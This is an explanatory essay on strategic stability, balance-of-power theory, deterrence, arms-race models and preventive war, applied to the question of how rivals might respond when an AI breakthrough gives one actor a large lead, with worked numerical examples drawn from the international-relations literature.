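# After an AI breakthrough shifts power: restoring a balance or relying on one side's control

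## What do strategic stability and balance of power mean?

A capability shift is a change in what one actor's technology can do that is large enough to alter the security of others. The atomic bomb, which only the United States had until 1949, caused one. Advanced AI may cause another, and the American company Anthropic already restricts access to its model Claude Mythos because of what it could do if misused. Those without the new capability, and sometimes those with it, then have two broad options. They can restore a balance, which means narrowing the gap in usable power by strengthening those behind, limiting the leader or protecting those exposed. Or they can rely on one holder, which means leaving the capability where it is and trusting that the holder will keep control of it and that its intentions will not change.

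Americans have argued for decades over a version of this choice that doesn't involve AI. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), from an institute that wants a smaller US military role abroad, describes two camps. "Primacists" think the United States should do what it takes to stay so far ahead everywhere that no one can challenge it. "Restrainers" think the attempt exhausts the country and drives its rivals together. Both camps use terms from nuclear strategy and international relations, several of which have more than one meaning.

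### Strategic stability

Nuclear strategists took the term "stability" from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance and an unstable one does not. The economist Thomas Schelling describes this history in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's essay collection *Strategic Stability* (2013). In the late 1950s, he and other strategists realized that two evenly matched nuclear arsenals could still be dangerous if each side could destroy the other's weapons by firing first.

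Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and then faces 50 enemy missiles with none of its own, so attacking would be foolish. If every missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles carry 200 warheads, enough to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker has 80 missiles left. The two arsenals are equal in both cases, but in the second case whoever fires first wins, and each government knows that the other can work this out too.

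There is no agreed definition of strategic stability. James Acton, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson, reports three uses that Edward Warner, a US official in the talks on the New START arms treaty, had noticed:

- Most narrowly, no one has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force.
- More broadly, nuclear-armed states do not fight each other.
- Most broadly, states in a region or the whole world live in peaceful and harmonious relations.

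PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes the narrow sense as its baseline. Acton prefers a still narrower definition, which counts only the fear of an enemy's first strike. By that definition, a country that fires a nuclear weapon to halt a conventional invasion has done something terrible but has not revealed an instability. The distinction matters because the two dangers need different remedies. Tougher missile silos and better early warning reduce the fear of a first strike, but they don't help a weak country that sees nuclear threats as its only answer to a stronger army.

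Governments are less careful about defining stability. By Acton's count, the main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review used "stability" and related words 49 times without defining them. Much of the Chinese literature that Acton cites treats symmetry as part of the concept, and therefore questions whether it can apply between China and a stronger United States. The example of the invented missiles is a reason not to define stability that way, because two sides with equal arsenals can still be unstable, and an unequal balance can be stable as long as the weaker side can hit back.

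Broadly, strategic stability is a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to attack first or to race for an advantage. The core idea is not specific to nuclear weapons.

Scholars disagree about how much strategic stability contributes to peace. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) argues that accidents, surprise attacks and arms races have rarely been the main causes of modern wars, and that political aims matter far more than the features of weapons. Acton had already replied to critics of this kind that the claim was only that neither side should feel pressed to shoot first once a dispute becomes severe, not that vulnerable missiles start disputes. These positions are compatible, because stability removes one cause of war without settling the underlying dispute. It may also make small wars more likely, since governments that feel safe from nuclear escalation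 can take more risks below that level. This is known as the stability–instability paradox. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, fits the idea, although Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls such conflicts between nuclear powers rare.

### When crisis stability and arms-race stability pull apart

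Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first during a crisis, and arms-race stability concerns the temptation to build up forces in peacetime. Acton regards both temptations as products of the same fear on different timescales. A government that fears its weapons are vulnerable might fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over several years.

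A measure that helps with one of the two may still hurt the other. A treaty that froze the ten-warhead missiles at 100 a side would halt the build-up but leave the temptation to fire first unchanged. Letting both countries add missile submarines, which are hard to find, would reduce that temptation, but it would also mean a build-up that each might misread.

Something like this happened after the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on strategic weapons in 1972. Gavin recounts that both accepted limits on the number of weapons and then raced to improve their quality. The United States spent heavily on accuracy, stealth and speed, which make it easier to destroy an enemy's weapons before they leave the ground. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe. The SS-20 passed the technical test for crisis stability because it was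 mobile and therefore hard to destroy, a quality that American negotiators had themselves recommended as stabilising. It still set off a competition, frightened NATO and led to the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War.

### The 1990 joint statement

The two superpowers put the narrow sense of strategic stability into an official document on 1 June 1990. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's text of the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990) gives the purpose of the planned talks: to make each side's forces better able to survive an attack, to "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and to find a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. The two governments agreed to do five things:

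1. Complete the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that year, hold consultations on further talks soon after signing it, and continue existing negotiations on missile defence and space.
2. Use the further talks to cut weapons in a stabilising way, with fewer warheads on each missile, priority for weapons that can survive an attack, and on-site inspection.
3. Tell each other at the start of every year, for as long as START lasted, what changes they planned in the numbers of their weapons.
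4. Pursue more measures against a war that begins through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough".
5. Call on other states to do their part, especially against the proliferation of nuclear weapons, meaning their spread to more holders.

These were mostly promises to negotiate, and START came seven months late, in July 1991. But the second item turns the missile arithmetic into policy, since fewer warheads per missile means less to gain from shooting first. The fourth matters most for a capability shift. In it, two rivals with tens of thousands of warheads between them agreed that a sudden technical advance could help to start a war, and that making military activity more predictable would lower the risk.

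No treaty has limited the strategic nuclear forces of the United States and Russia since New START expired in February 2026. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the two-superpower model to a world with three nuclear peers.

### Balance of power

"Balance of power" can refer to a distribution, a policy or a theory, and arguments go wrong when people slide between them.

As a distribution, the balance of power describes how much power each actor has. Some writers use the term for any distribution, however lopsided. Others, more usefully, reserve it for a distribution in which no actor can dominate the rest. The looser usage produces odd results. Defense Priorities points out that when advocates of American primacy speak of a "favorable" balance of power, they mean an imbalance with the United States on top.

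As a policy, balance of power means trying to stop any state from becoming dominant. A state can do this by building up its own strength ("internal balancing") or by making alliances and dividing its rivals ("external balancing"). Britain is the standard example because it repeatedly joined the weaker coalition in Europe against the strongest land power, from Habsburg Spain to Nazi Germany.

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states, with no world government to protect them, will band together against any state that threatens to dominate, so balances will keep re-forming. The evidence for this is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and found in them strong grounds for rejecting the claim that equilibrium is the normal condition of international relations. Nexon also distinguished the theory that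 balances recur from theories about when states try to balance and theories about when a balance exists. States may try to balance and fail, and a balance may arise that nobody planned. So a government that wants a balance has to work for one rather than assume it will form on its own.

### Deterrence and its conditions

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would make the attack not worthwhile. During the Cold War, an American nuclear attack on Soviet cities would have led to a Soviet attack on American cities, and both governments knew it.

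A threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons depends on having weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike. The ability to retaliate after such a strike is called second-strike capability. In 1957 an official American committee concluded that the country's retaliatory force might not survive a surprise attack. The United States responded by keeping some bombers in the air at all times and putting missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later told the Senate it was good news that the Soviets were making their forces invulnerable too. Some senators wondered why he did not want Soviet forces to be vulnerable. Schelling's account in Colby and Gerson explains that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they believed their own forces were vulnerable.

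McNamara's reasoning offered a way to avoid the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In the summer of 1961, during a standoff over Berlin, American officials examined a plan for a nuclear first strike. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev heard of it early the next year. According to Acton, this appears to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba, which the United States then saw as a threat.

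How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. Trenches, barbed wire and machine guns favoured the defender in the First World War, and attackers died in huge numbers to gain a few miles. The ten-warhead missile favours the attacker. When attacking is easy, waiting is dangerous, so even a government that wants only safety has a reason to arm quickly or strike early.

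### A lead, a monopoly and a decisive advantage

An actor has a lead when it has more or better technology than its rivals. It has a monopoly when no rival has the technology. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

A big lead is not necessarily decisive, though people often treat it as if it were. In 1951, according to Michael Gerson's figures in Colby and Gerson, the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25, a ratio of about seventeen to one. American officials were still alarmed, because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces and even a few bombs might do enormous damage in a surprise attack. In November 1950 the Central Intelligence Agency had warned that the Soviets might deliberately provoke a war before the end of 1954.

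A monopoly can also fall short of decisive advantage if the holder has too few weapons, cannot deliver them or is unwilling to use them. What rivals could still do after the leader's best move is therefore a better test of decisive advantage than what the leader has. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to destroy or block nearly all of the rival's second-strike capability, because a single surviving submarine can destroy several cities.

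### Who the actors are

Private companies build the most capable AI models, so balance-of-power theory, which treats states as the main actors, is incomplete for AI. A company can hold a capability its own government lacks, and it may have customers in countries its government regards as rivals. Perry World House expects company involvement to make agreements on military technology less certain and perhaps shorter-lived. It also sees an advantage in commercial standards and testing methods, which are partly public and therefore easier for negotiators to refer to than secret government programmes.

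States and companies also contain factions that want different things. Gavin, for example, attributes the SS-20's deployment to Soviet military chiefs who disliked the 1972 agreements and put pressure on the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. A company's directors, investors, executives and engineers may disagree about whether to sell a capability, keep it or give it to the state. Saying that "the United States" or "Anthropic" holds a capability is shorthand for saying that particular people can use it for now.

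### What each response has to assume

Restoring a balance is the better response only if the gap can close before the leader exploits its advantage or a frightened rival starts a preventive war, which is a war fought now because the rival expects to be weaker later. Deterrence also has to work on the new holders, and each has to be able to survive a first strike. Otherwise, the result is the ten-warhead case with more actors. If balancing means proliferation, the added risk of accident, theft and misuse has to be smaller than the risk of domination by one actor. Limiting the leader or protecting those exposed avoids the risks of proliferation, but it requires the leader's consent, effective pressure on the leader, or a defence that works.

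Relying on one holder works only if it can keep control of the capability against thieves and its own factions. Its lead has to last, or the arrangement only postpones the problem. Its intentions have to be good and stay good after an election, a coup or a change of management. Rivals also have to believe all of this, and Defense Priorities gives the usual reason they will not, which is that states can never be certain of one another's intentions and so cannot safely depend on goodwill alone. Even a well-meaning holder may face a commitment problem, in which a rising actor cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. If it cannot solve that problem, its rivals may race or attack just as they would if it meant them harm.

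## Is peace more secure under a balance or under one dominant power?

Scholars of international relations disagree about this. Some think states keep the peace when none of them can count on winning a war, while others think they keep it when everybody already knows who would win. These views imply opposite advice when an AI breakthrough puts one side ahead. On the first view, the danger lasts until rivals catch up, whereas on the second, the danger comes from their catching up.

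### The case for balance

Hans Morgenthau's textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948) assumes that states, like people, want power over others, so a state that outgrows its neighbours will sooner or later make demands on them. The neighbours arm or form alliances, and once their combined strength is close to that of the ambitious state, its leaders can no longer be confident of winning, so they hold back. Morgenthau expected this peace to be uneasy. No government can measure power exactly, so each wants a margin of safety, which it can have only if the other side is weaker.

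Kenneth Waltz reached a similar conclusion in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) without assuming that states crave power. He argued that states that merely want to survive will join the weaker side, because the stronger side could dominate them. Waltz also thought two great powers were safer than several. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), illustrates the reasoning with two crises. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could force these allies to back down because it did not need them for its defence. In 1914 Germany felt it could not do without Austria-Hungary, its one European ally, so it backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia and ended up in a world war. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer had argued in 1964 that several powers were safer, because a government with many rivals to watch cannot concentrate on an arms race against one of them. Waltz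 thought this divided attention would lead to miscalculation.

John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) is more pessimistic. It argues that no state can know how much power is enough, so the safest position is to dominate every state within reach, and great powers look for chances to do so. A balance exists only because other states block these attempts. On this view, a government that gains a dangerous capability first will use its lead to gain more power, whatever its leaders said beforehand.

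*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) cites an older argument by Arnold Wolfers that a balance might protect peace better over time than the dominance of any one country, however peaceful that country currently seemed, because a balance restrains every country. Wolfers needed to assume only that people might misjudge the dominant country or that it might later change.

### The case for dominance

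A. F. K. Organski's *World Politics* (1958) argued that peace is more secure under one dominant power than under a balance. Much weaker states don't attack because they would lose, and the dominant power doesn't need to attack because the others give way. It and its friends write the rules of trade and territory and benefit from them. The risk of war rises when a large country that had no part in writing the rules industrialises and grows faster than the leader. As it draws level, both sides can imagine winning, and the newcomer has something to fight for. Organski called this a power transition. He and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) and found that major wars occurred only in periods when one leading contender was overtaking another, and in only about half of those periods.

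Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes a cycle in which the winner of a great war distributes territory, trading rights and prestige according to each state's power at the time. Over the following decades, the winner's costs of policing this arrangement rise and its technology spreads to other states, so power shifts while the distribution of benefits stays the same. Eventually a rising state is getting much less than it could win by force. Unless the leader accommodates it, another great war produces a new winner and a new arrangement.

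After the Soviet Union collapsed, many scholars expected other states to balance against the United States soon. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that a world with one great power would be peaceful and would last. The American lead was so large that no rival could base a policy on beating the United States, which removed the contest for leadership that had caused earlier great wars. The United States also had the means and the motive to keep up alliances that calmed disputes among other countries, and those countries found it easier to side with the United States than to oppose it. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would lose interest and withdraw, so even his argument depends partly on how the dominant power chooses to act.

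### Why weakness can prevent war and also provoke it

Each school identifies a real effect. Suppose state A becomes stronger relative to state B. Fighting is now a worse option for B, so B is more likely to accept any particular demand. But A knows this and demands more. Organski emphasised B's willingness to give way, and the advocates of balance emphasised A's larger demands. Powell built a mathematical model to find out which effect is stronger. In it, two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and either can attack instead of negotiating further.

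A simplified version of the calculation uses three quantities. Let *q* be the share of the territory that A already holds, *p* the chance that A would win a war in which the winner takes everything, and *c* the losses A would suffer from the war, measured in the same units as the territory. Fighting is worth *p* − *c* to A, so A prefers it to the existing division only if *p* − *c* is greater than *q*.

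Suppose two sides, A and B, each hold half of a territory. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's total value by fighting. At even odds, each side can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, which is less than the 0.5 it already has. If a new weapon raises A's chance of winning to 0.8, A can expect 0.7 from fighting, so it wants a new division. If A had already held 80 per cent of the territory, neither side would gain by fighting at the new odds.

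In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on the gap between what a state has and what it could take by force, not on whether the two sides are equally powerful. Gilpin explains great wars by the same gap. A gap need not lead to war, because the other state can concede enough to satisfy the first. Bargaining fails in the model only because each side is unsure how willing the other is to fight, so one of them may offer too little. Powell held the odds of winning fixed during the bargaining and did not consider what happens when both sides expect them to keep changing, which is the situation behind preventive war.

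A sudden capability shift opens a gap between the odds of winning a war and the existing borders, markets and treaties, because the odds change while the rest stays as it was. Restoring a balance closes the gap by moving the odds back. Concessions to the leader also close it, and they look like a success if we count only wars, even though the weaker side may have lost much of its independence.

### Counting wars among the major powers

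J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey ran an early and much-cited test in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972). They measured each major power's strength from 1820 to 1965 by its total population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel output, military spending and number of troops. They then calculated how concentrated that strength was, on an index from 0 (all the powers are equal) to 1 (one power has everything). If one of five powers has 60 per cent of the strength and the other four have 10 per cent each, the index is 0.5.

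Singer and his colleagues measured the distribution of power at roughly five-year intervals and compared each measurement with the amount of war in the years that followed. They measured war in nation-months, so three powers fighting for ten months count as 30. Powell reports that they found an even distribution to be more peaceful in the nineteenth century but less peaceful in the twentieth.

The twentieth-century result probably owes a lot to the two world wars. Each century supplies only about fifteen readings, and measuring war in nation-months gives enormous weight to long wars with many participants. Wayman, who worked with the same data, found that power was least concentrated around 1900 and again just before the Second World War. Because both world wars followed periods of relative equality, they could by themselves account for the apparent link between equality and war.

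Later studies did not settle the matter. In Powell's survey of them, Siverson and Tennefoss favoured an even distribution of power, while Kim and Moul favoured preponderance. Maoz found no significant relation, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman. Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992) found that wars were most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both ends. If that is right, both schools are correct that the distribution they recommend makes war less likely than a middling one does.

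Part of the confusion comes from treating the number of wars and their size as the same thing. Wayman called the system multipolar when the two largest powers held no more than half of all major-power capabilities. The system was multipolar 34 per cent of the time between 1815 and 1965, and 27 per cent of the interstate wars involving major powers began in those years, so wars were no more common when power was more evenly distributed. But three-quarters of the wars that began in multipolar years were large, compared with a quarter when two powers held most of the capabilities. The difference is smaller with a different cutoff for what counts as a large war.

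Alliances have to be measured separately from power, because the two were almost completely uncorrelated in Wayman's data. When alliance blocs loosened in the twentieth century, less war tended to follow, though this was not true in the nineteenth. Bueno de Mesquita had reported the opposite for the twentieth century, and the difference may come from how each of them counted. Bueno de Mesquita grouped all states into clusters and counted the possible pairs of clusters. In 1960 one cluster consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the other ten raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, so it affected the measure as much as NATO did. Wayman counted only major powers, and by that measure the world was more divided into two camps in the 1950s than at any time since Napoleon. By Bueno de Mesquita's measure, the 1950s were among the least divided periods.

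### Do balances form at all?

The tests so far examine whether a given distribution of power leads to war. Waltz also claimed that hegemony always leads to balance in the end. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, pointed out that nearly all the evidence for this claim came from modern Europe, where the theory also originated. They assembled eight studies of other systems, including the ancient Middle East under Assyrian pressure, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, the warring states of ancient China and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

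Contrary to much of the conventional wisdom, rivals often fail to combine against a state that threatens to dominate them. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin each overcame rivals who could have joined forces but didn't, or did so too late. A government that stands up to the leader bears the burden itself, while its neighbours share the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for another to act. A single power became likely to dominate when it could govern conquered land well enough to draw strength from it, and when no new great power arrived from outside the system. Europe was unusual because outsiders such as Russia and later the United States kept arriving.

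These studies examine whether balances of power form, not whether they bring peace. They still count against a common argument for not worrying about a capability shift, that the others will catch up because they always have. Leaders sometimes won permanently, particularly when each gain supplied resources for the next.

### How often the dominant power fights

Dominance by one power might still be more peaceful than a balance. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011) tests this by counting "great power years", so that two great powers over ten years make twenty, because the number of great powers differs between periods.

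| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars between states involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |

The four wars in the last column are Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, and the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq with the fighting that followed. Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when only one exists. But small states lose an option they had during the Cold War, when a country threatened by one superpower could turn to the other, and the resulting confrontation made both superpowers cautious. With only one great power, a small state that distrusts it has to give in or arm itself, and the great power may attack to stop it from arming. This can happen even if the great power wants only to preserve the status quo, because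 the small state cannot be sure of that.

A dominant power may not stay defensive for long. Monteiro describes American policy in the 1990s as mostly defensive, but between late 2001 and 2005 the United States set out to replace governments in the Middle East, even though its share of world power had hardly changed.

Wohlforth (2012) replied that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths, the chance that any given state was at war or the chance that any given person would die in organised violence. Wohlforth called Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". This objection has some merit, since eleven of the thirteen war years fall after the attacks of September 2001, and one country over 22 years is a tiny sample. But Wohlforth's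 numbers don't show that American dominance caused the peace, because nuclear weapons, trade and the spread of democracy could also explain it.

Wohlforth's figures are more useful for judging the risk of a world war, or the average person's risk of dying in any war, while Monteiro's are more relevant to a government that has no nuclear deterrent and is on bad terms with the dominant power.

Wohlforth wrote a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In his 1999 article, he had conceded that his argument was weaker for conflicts between a second-tier power and a smaller state without close ties to the leading power, which fairly describes that war. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth said in an essay that the world still had only one great power by then, but the Cato Institute, in its reply, calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past".

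### Richardson's equations

Restoring a balance usually means that somebody arms, and arming may bring on the war it was supposed to prevent. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned this worry into mathematics. The fullest version is *Arms and Insecurity*, which appeared in 1960, after Richardson's death. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two states, the changes in a year are:

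- change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first term represents fear, which leads each state to add weapons in proportion to what the other has. The second represents fatigue, since weapons are expensive and a large stock discourages buying more. The third is a constant for grievance or ambition, which pushes a state to arm regardless of what its rival does.

In a simple example, two identical states each start with 10 units and a grievance of 4. In a calm setting, fear is 0.2 and fatigue is 0.4, so each state adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 + 4 = 2 units in the first year. In a tense setting, fear is 0.4 and fatigue is 0.2, so each state adds 6.

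| Year | Calm: arms of each state | Tense: arms of each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 42.2 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 54.6 |

The calm pair slowly approaches 20 units each and levels off, while the tense pair keeps arming. In general, a pair settles down when *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that the product of the two sides' fatigue is greater than the product of their fear. Grievance is not part of this condition. Even with grievance set to zero, the tense pair goes from 10 to 12 to 14.4. This is a pure case of the security dilemma, because both states keep arming out of fear although neither wants anything from the other.

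However, Richardson's equations don't model the outbreak of war, though he suspected that a runaway arms race would end in one. The states in the model also don't think ahead, negotiate or notice that they are in a race. Richardson's best-known fit to real data used the military budgets of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913. The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because five annual budgets give only four yearly changes, and a straight line can fit four points by chance.

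### Jervis's four cases

Richardson's fear term is only a number. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) offers an explanation for its size. Jervis asked whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether a state's preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. The answers combine into four cases.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
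|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look the same** | The most dangerous case. A state that wants only safety has to arm in a way that looks aggressive, and waiting is risky. | Arming still alarms others, but a small response is enough to restore their safety. |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can identify themselves by what they buy, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | The safest case. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

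Offensive and defensive preparations are hard to tell apart. A fortress is defensive, but it can hold a border with few troops and free the rest of the army to attack elsewhere. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual roles of weapon and shield. A missile that can hit only cities is useful mainly for retaliation, so it helps to keep the peace, while a shield over a government's own cities might let it strike first and escape the consequences. AI that finds flaws in software is harder still to classify, because the same list of flaws can be used equally well to repair a system or to break into it. Even a well-meaning holder cannot prove its intentions by pointing to what it has built, which puts such AI in the top row.

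The other half of the scheme, that easy attack causes war, fits the historical record poorly. If it were right, wars should have been more common when attackers had the advantage. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds the reverse, with war less frequent in periods of greater offensive advantage and the nineteenth century "extraordinarily peaceful". One possible reason is that a government thinks harder before starting a war of quick conquest because it might lose everything.

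How a war is classified also depends on whether one codes the real advantage or the perceived one. Defenders had the advantage in the First World War, but in 1914 most general staffs believed that a fast offensive would win. Coding the war by what the generals believed therefore moves it from the cases where defence was strong to Jervis's most dangerous case.

### Do arms races end in war?

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) compared 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965, and seemed to show clearly that disputes were more likely to escalate to war if an arms race had come first. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis with different rules in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), and most of the effect disappeared.

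| | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, became wars | Disputes without one | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

In Wallace's count, disputes that followed an arms race were about twenty times as likely to become wars as disputes that didn't. In Diehl's count, they were less than twice as likely, and ten of the thirteen wars had no arms race before them.

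Wallace and Diehl first disagreed about what counted as a single case. Wallace split big wars into pairs of states, so a world war with several major powers on each side entered the table many times, as if each pair had separately decided to fight. Since both world wars followed arms races, this added many cases to the "race, then war" box. Diehl merged pairs that belonged to the same dispute.

Wallace and Diehl also defined an arms race differently. Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two states' military spending and called a high product a race. If one state's spending grows at 45 per cent a year and its rival's at 2 per cent, the product is 90. Growth rates of 10 and 9 per cent also give 90, although only the second pair looks much like a race. Diehl required both states to raise spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years before the dispute, a rule that can miss a race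 that paused briefly before the dispute.

Diehl was right to count each war once, and Wallace's 82 per cent is not a usable estimate of the risk. But Diehl's 25 per cent rests on only twelve disputes, and if two more of them had ended in war, the figure would have been 42 per cent. The counts are consistent with a modest danger from arms races, but they give no support for treating war as the inevitable result of a race. Even a strong correlation would not show that the weapons caused the fighting, since two governments that expect to fight over a province will both arm for it.

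### From years to months

These tables don't show the risk of an AI capability shift. A shift that began and ended within eighteen months could fall between two of Singer's measurements. His index of strength counts steel production and soldiers, so a new AI model inside a private company would barely change it. Diehl's rule requires three years of rising military budgets, but companies pay for most AI development themselves, so an AI buildup might not meet it.

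The speed of the shift also affects the theories in different ways. Organski and Gilpin were writing about national growth, which takes decades and gives a leader time to offer a rising state a better deal. A shift within months would remove most of that time. It could also carry one side past the middle range where Mansfield found the most wars, although rivals who saw this coming might act to stop it. Alliances take years to negotiate, and the states around Assyria and Qin failed to form effective ones even with far more time. A balance that has to appear within months would need arrangements that already exist, such as a standing agreement to share a defence.

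Richardson's equations assume that each side knows what the other has. Governments could count battleships in a harbour, but they mostly have to guess at a rival's unreleased software, and they respond to an overestimate as they would to real weapons. In the tense setting above, a state that believes its rival has 20 units when the rival has only 10 adds 10 units in the first year instead of 6. The rival then responds to the 4 extra units, which are real.

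Powell's argument about the gap between power and benefits and Monteiro's point about small states with nobody to turn to apply whether change is fast or slow. Both suggest that the states most exposed to a sudden AI lead are those that have something the leader wants and no deterrent or protector.

The modern record does not show what a decisive advantage would do. Monteiro classes every other nuclear-armed state as able to deter the United States, even at the height of American dominance. Monteiro also leaves 1945 to 1949 out of the one-power period, because the Soviet army outmatched American forces on land in Europe and Asia. The figures for American dominance, including Wohlforth's reassuring ones, therefore come from two decades when the strongest rivals of the United States could still deter it. Monteiro's theory would not apply to a leader that could control how all other states behave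 abroad.

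## Why is a rapid shift in power dangerous in itself?

Powell's model of two states dividing a territory assumes that each side's odds of winning a war stay fixed while they bargain. When those odds are shifting, a government can have good reason to start a war even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

### Why a declining state might attack

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight when war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. The usual account of preventive war is that a declining state attacks because it expects its rival to attack later. This doesn't explain why the two states fail to settle. The rising state has reason to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it should offer the declining state enough to keep the peace.

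A rising state would have to make many of its promised concessions later, when it no longer needs to, which is known as the commitment problem. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. Fearon gives the example of Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough of the oil the United States depended on to drive a hard bargain.

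This argument assumes that the two states understand each other perfectly, so it doesn't depend on suspicion about motives. The rising state's promise is worthless only because that state will later do better by breaking it. Being sincere when it makes the promise doesn't help much, because the declining state would have to be sure that its rival still won't want more when more is easy to get.

### A worked example

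Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a region. Each values next year's revenue at 0.9 times this year's. With this yearly discount factor, *d*, holding the prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) = 10. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good. The declining side would win with probability *p1* this year and *p2* from next year onwards, and a war would cost it *c*.

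1. A war now is worth *p1*/(1 − *d*) − *c* to the declining side.
2. If it waits, the most the rising side can give it this year is the entire prize, worth 1.
3. From next year, the rising side will concede only what the declining side could then get by fighting, *p2*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If that is negative, it will concede nothing.
4. Seen from today, everything from next year onwards counts for 0.9 of its value.

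So the declining side fights if

*p1*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *p2*/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets.

| Declining side | Chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader about to lose its monopoly | 0.9, then 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 3.7 | Fights |
| Laggard about to be left behind | 0.5, then 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Fights |
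| Side in slow decline | 0.55, then 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.7 | Does not fight |
| The same leader, facing a costlier war | 0.9, then 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | Does not fight |

In the first row, war is worth 7 to the leader, the same as receiving 0.7 of the prize every year. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave the leader 0.75 a year. The other side's 0.25 a year would be worth 2.5, while a war it would probably lose is worth at most 1. But a year later the leader could get only 3 by fighting, so the other side could cut the leader's share to 0.3 a year without provoking a war. Because the leader can foresee this, it fights now instead of accepting the deal.

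### Speed and cost

The leader fights because its odds fall so far in a single year. If they fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over twenty years, by two percentage points a year, it would never fight. In the first year, war would still be worth 7, but waiting would be worth 7.12 (1 + 0.9 × 6.8), and the advantage of waiting would then grow. If the same fall were spread evenly over ten years, the leader would slightly prefer war at the start, by 7 to 6.94.

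In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down, which is that power shifts from one period to the next by more than the "bargaining surplus". This surplus is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. It exists only because war is wasteful, so bargaining can survive larger shifts in power when war would be more destructive.

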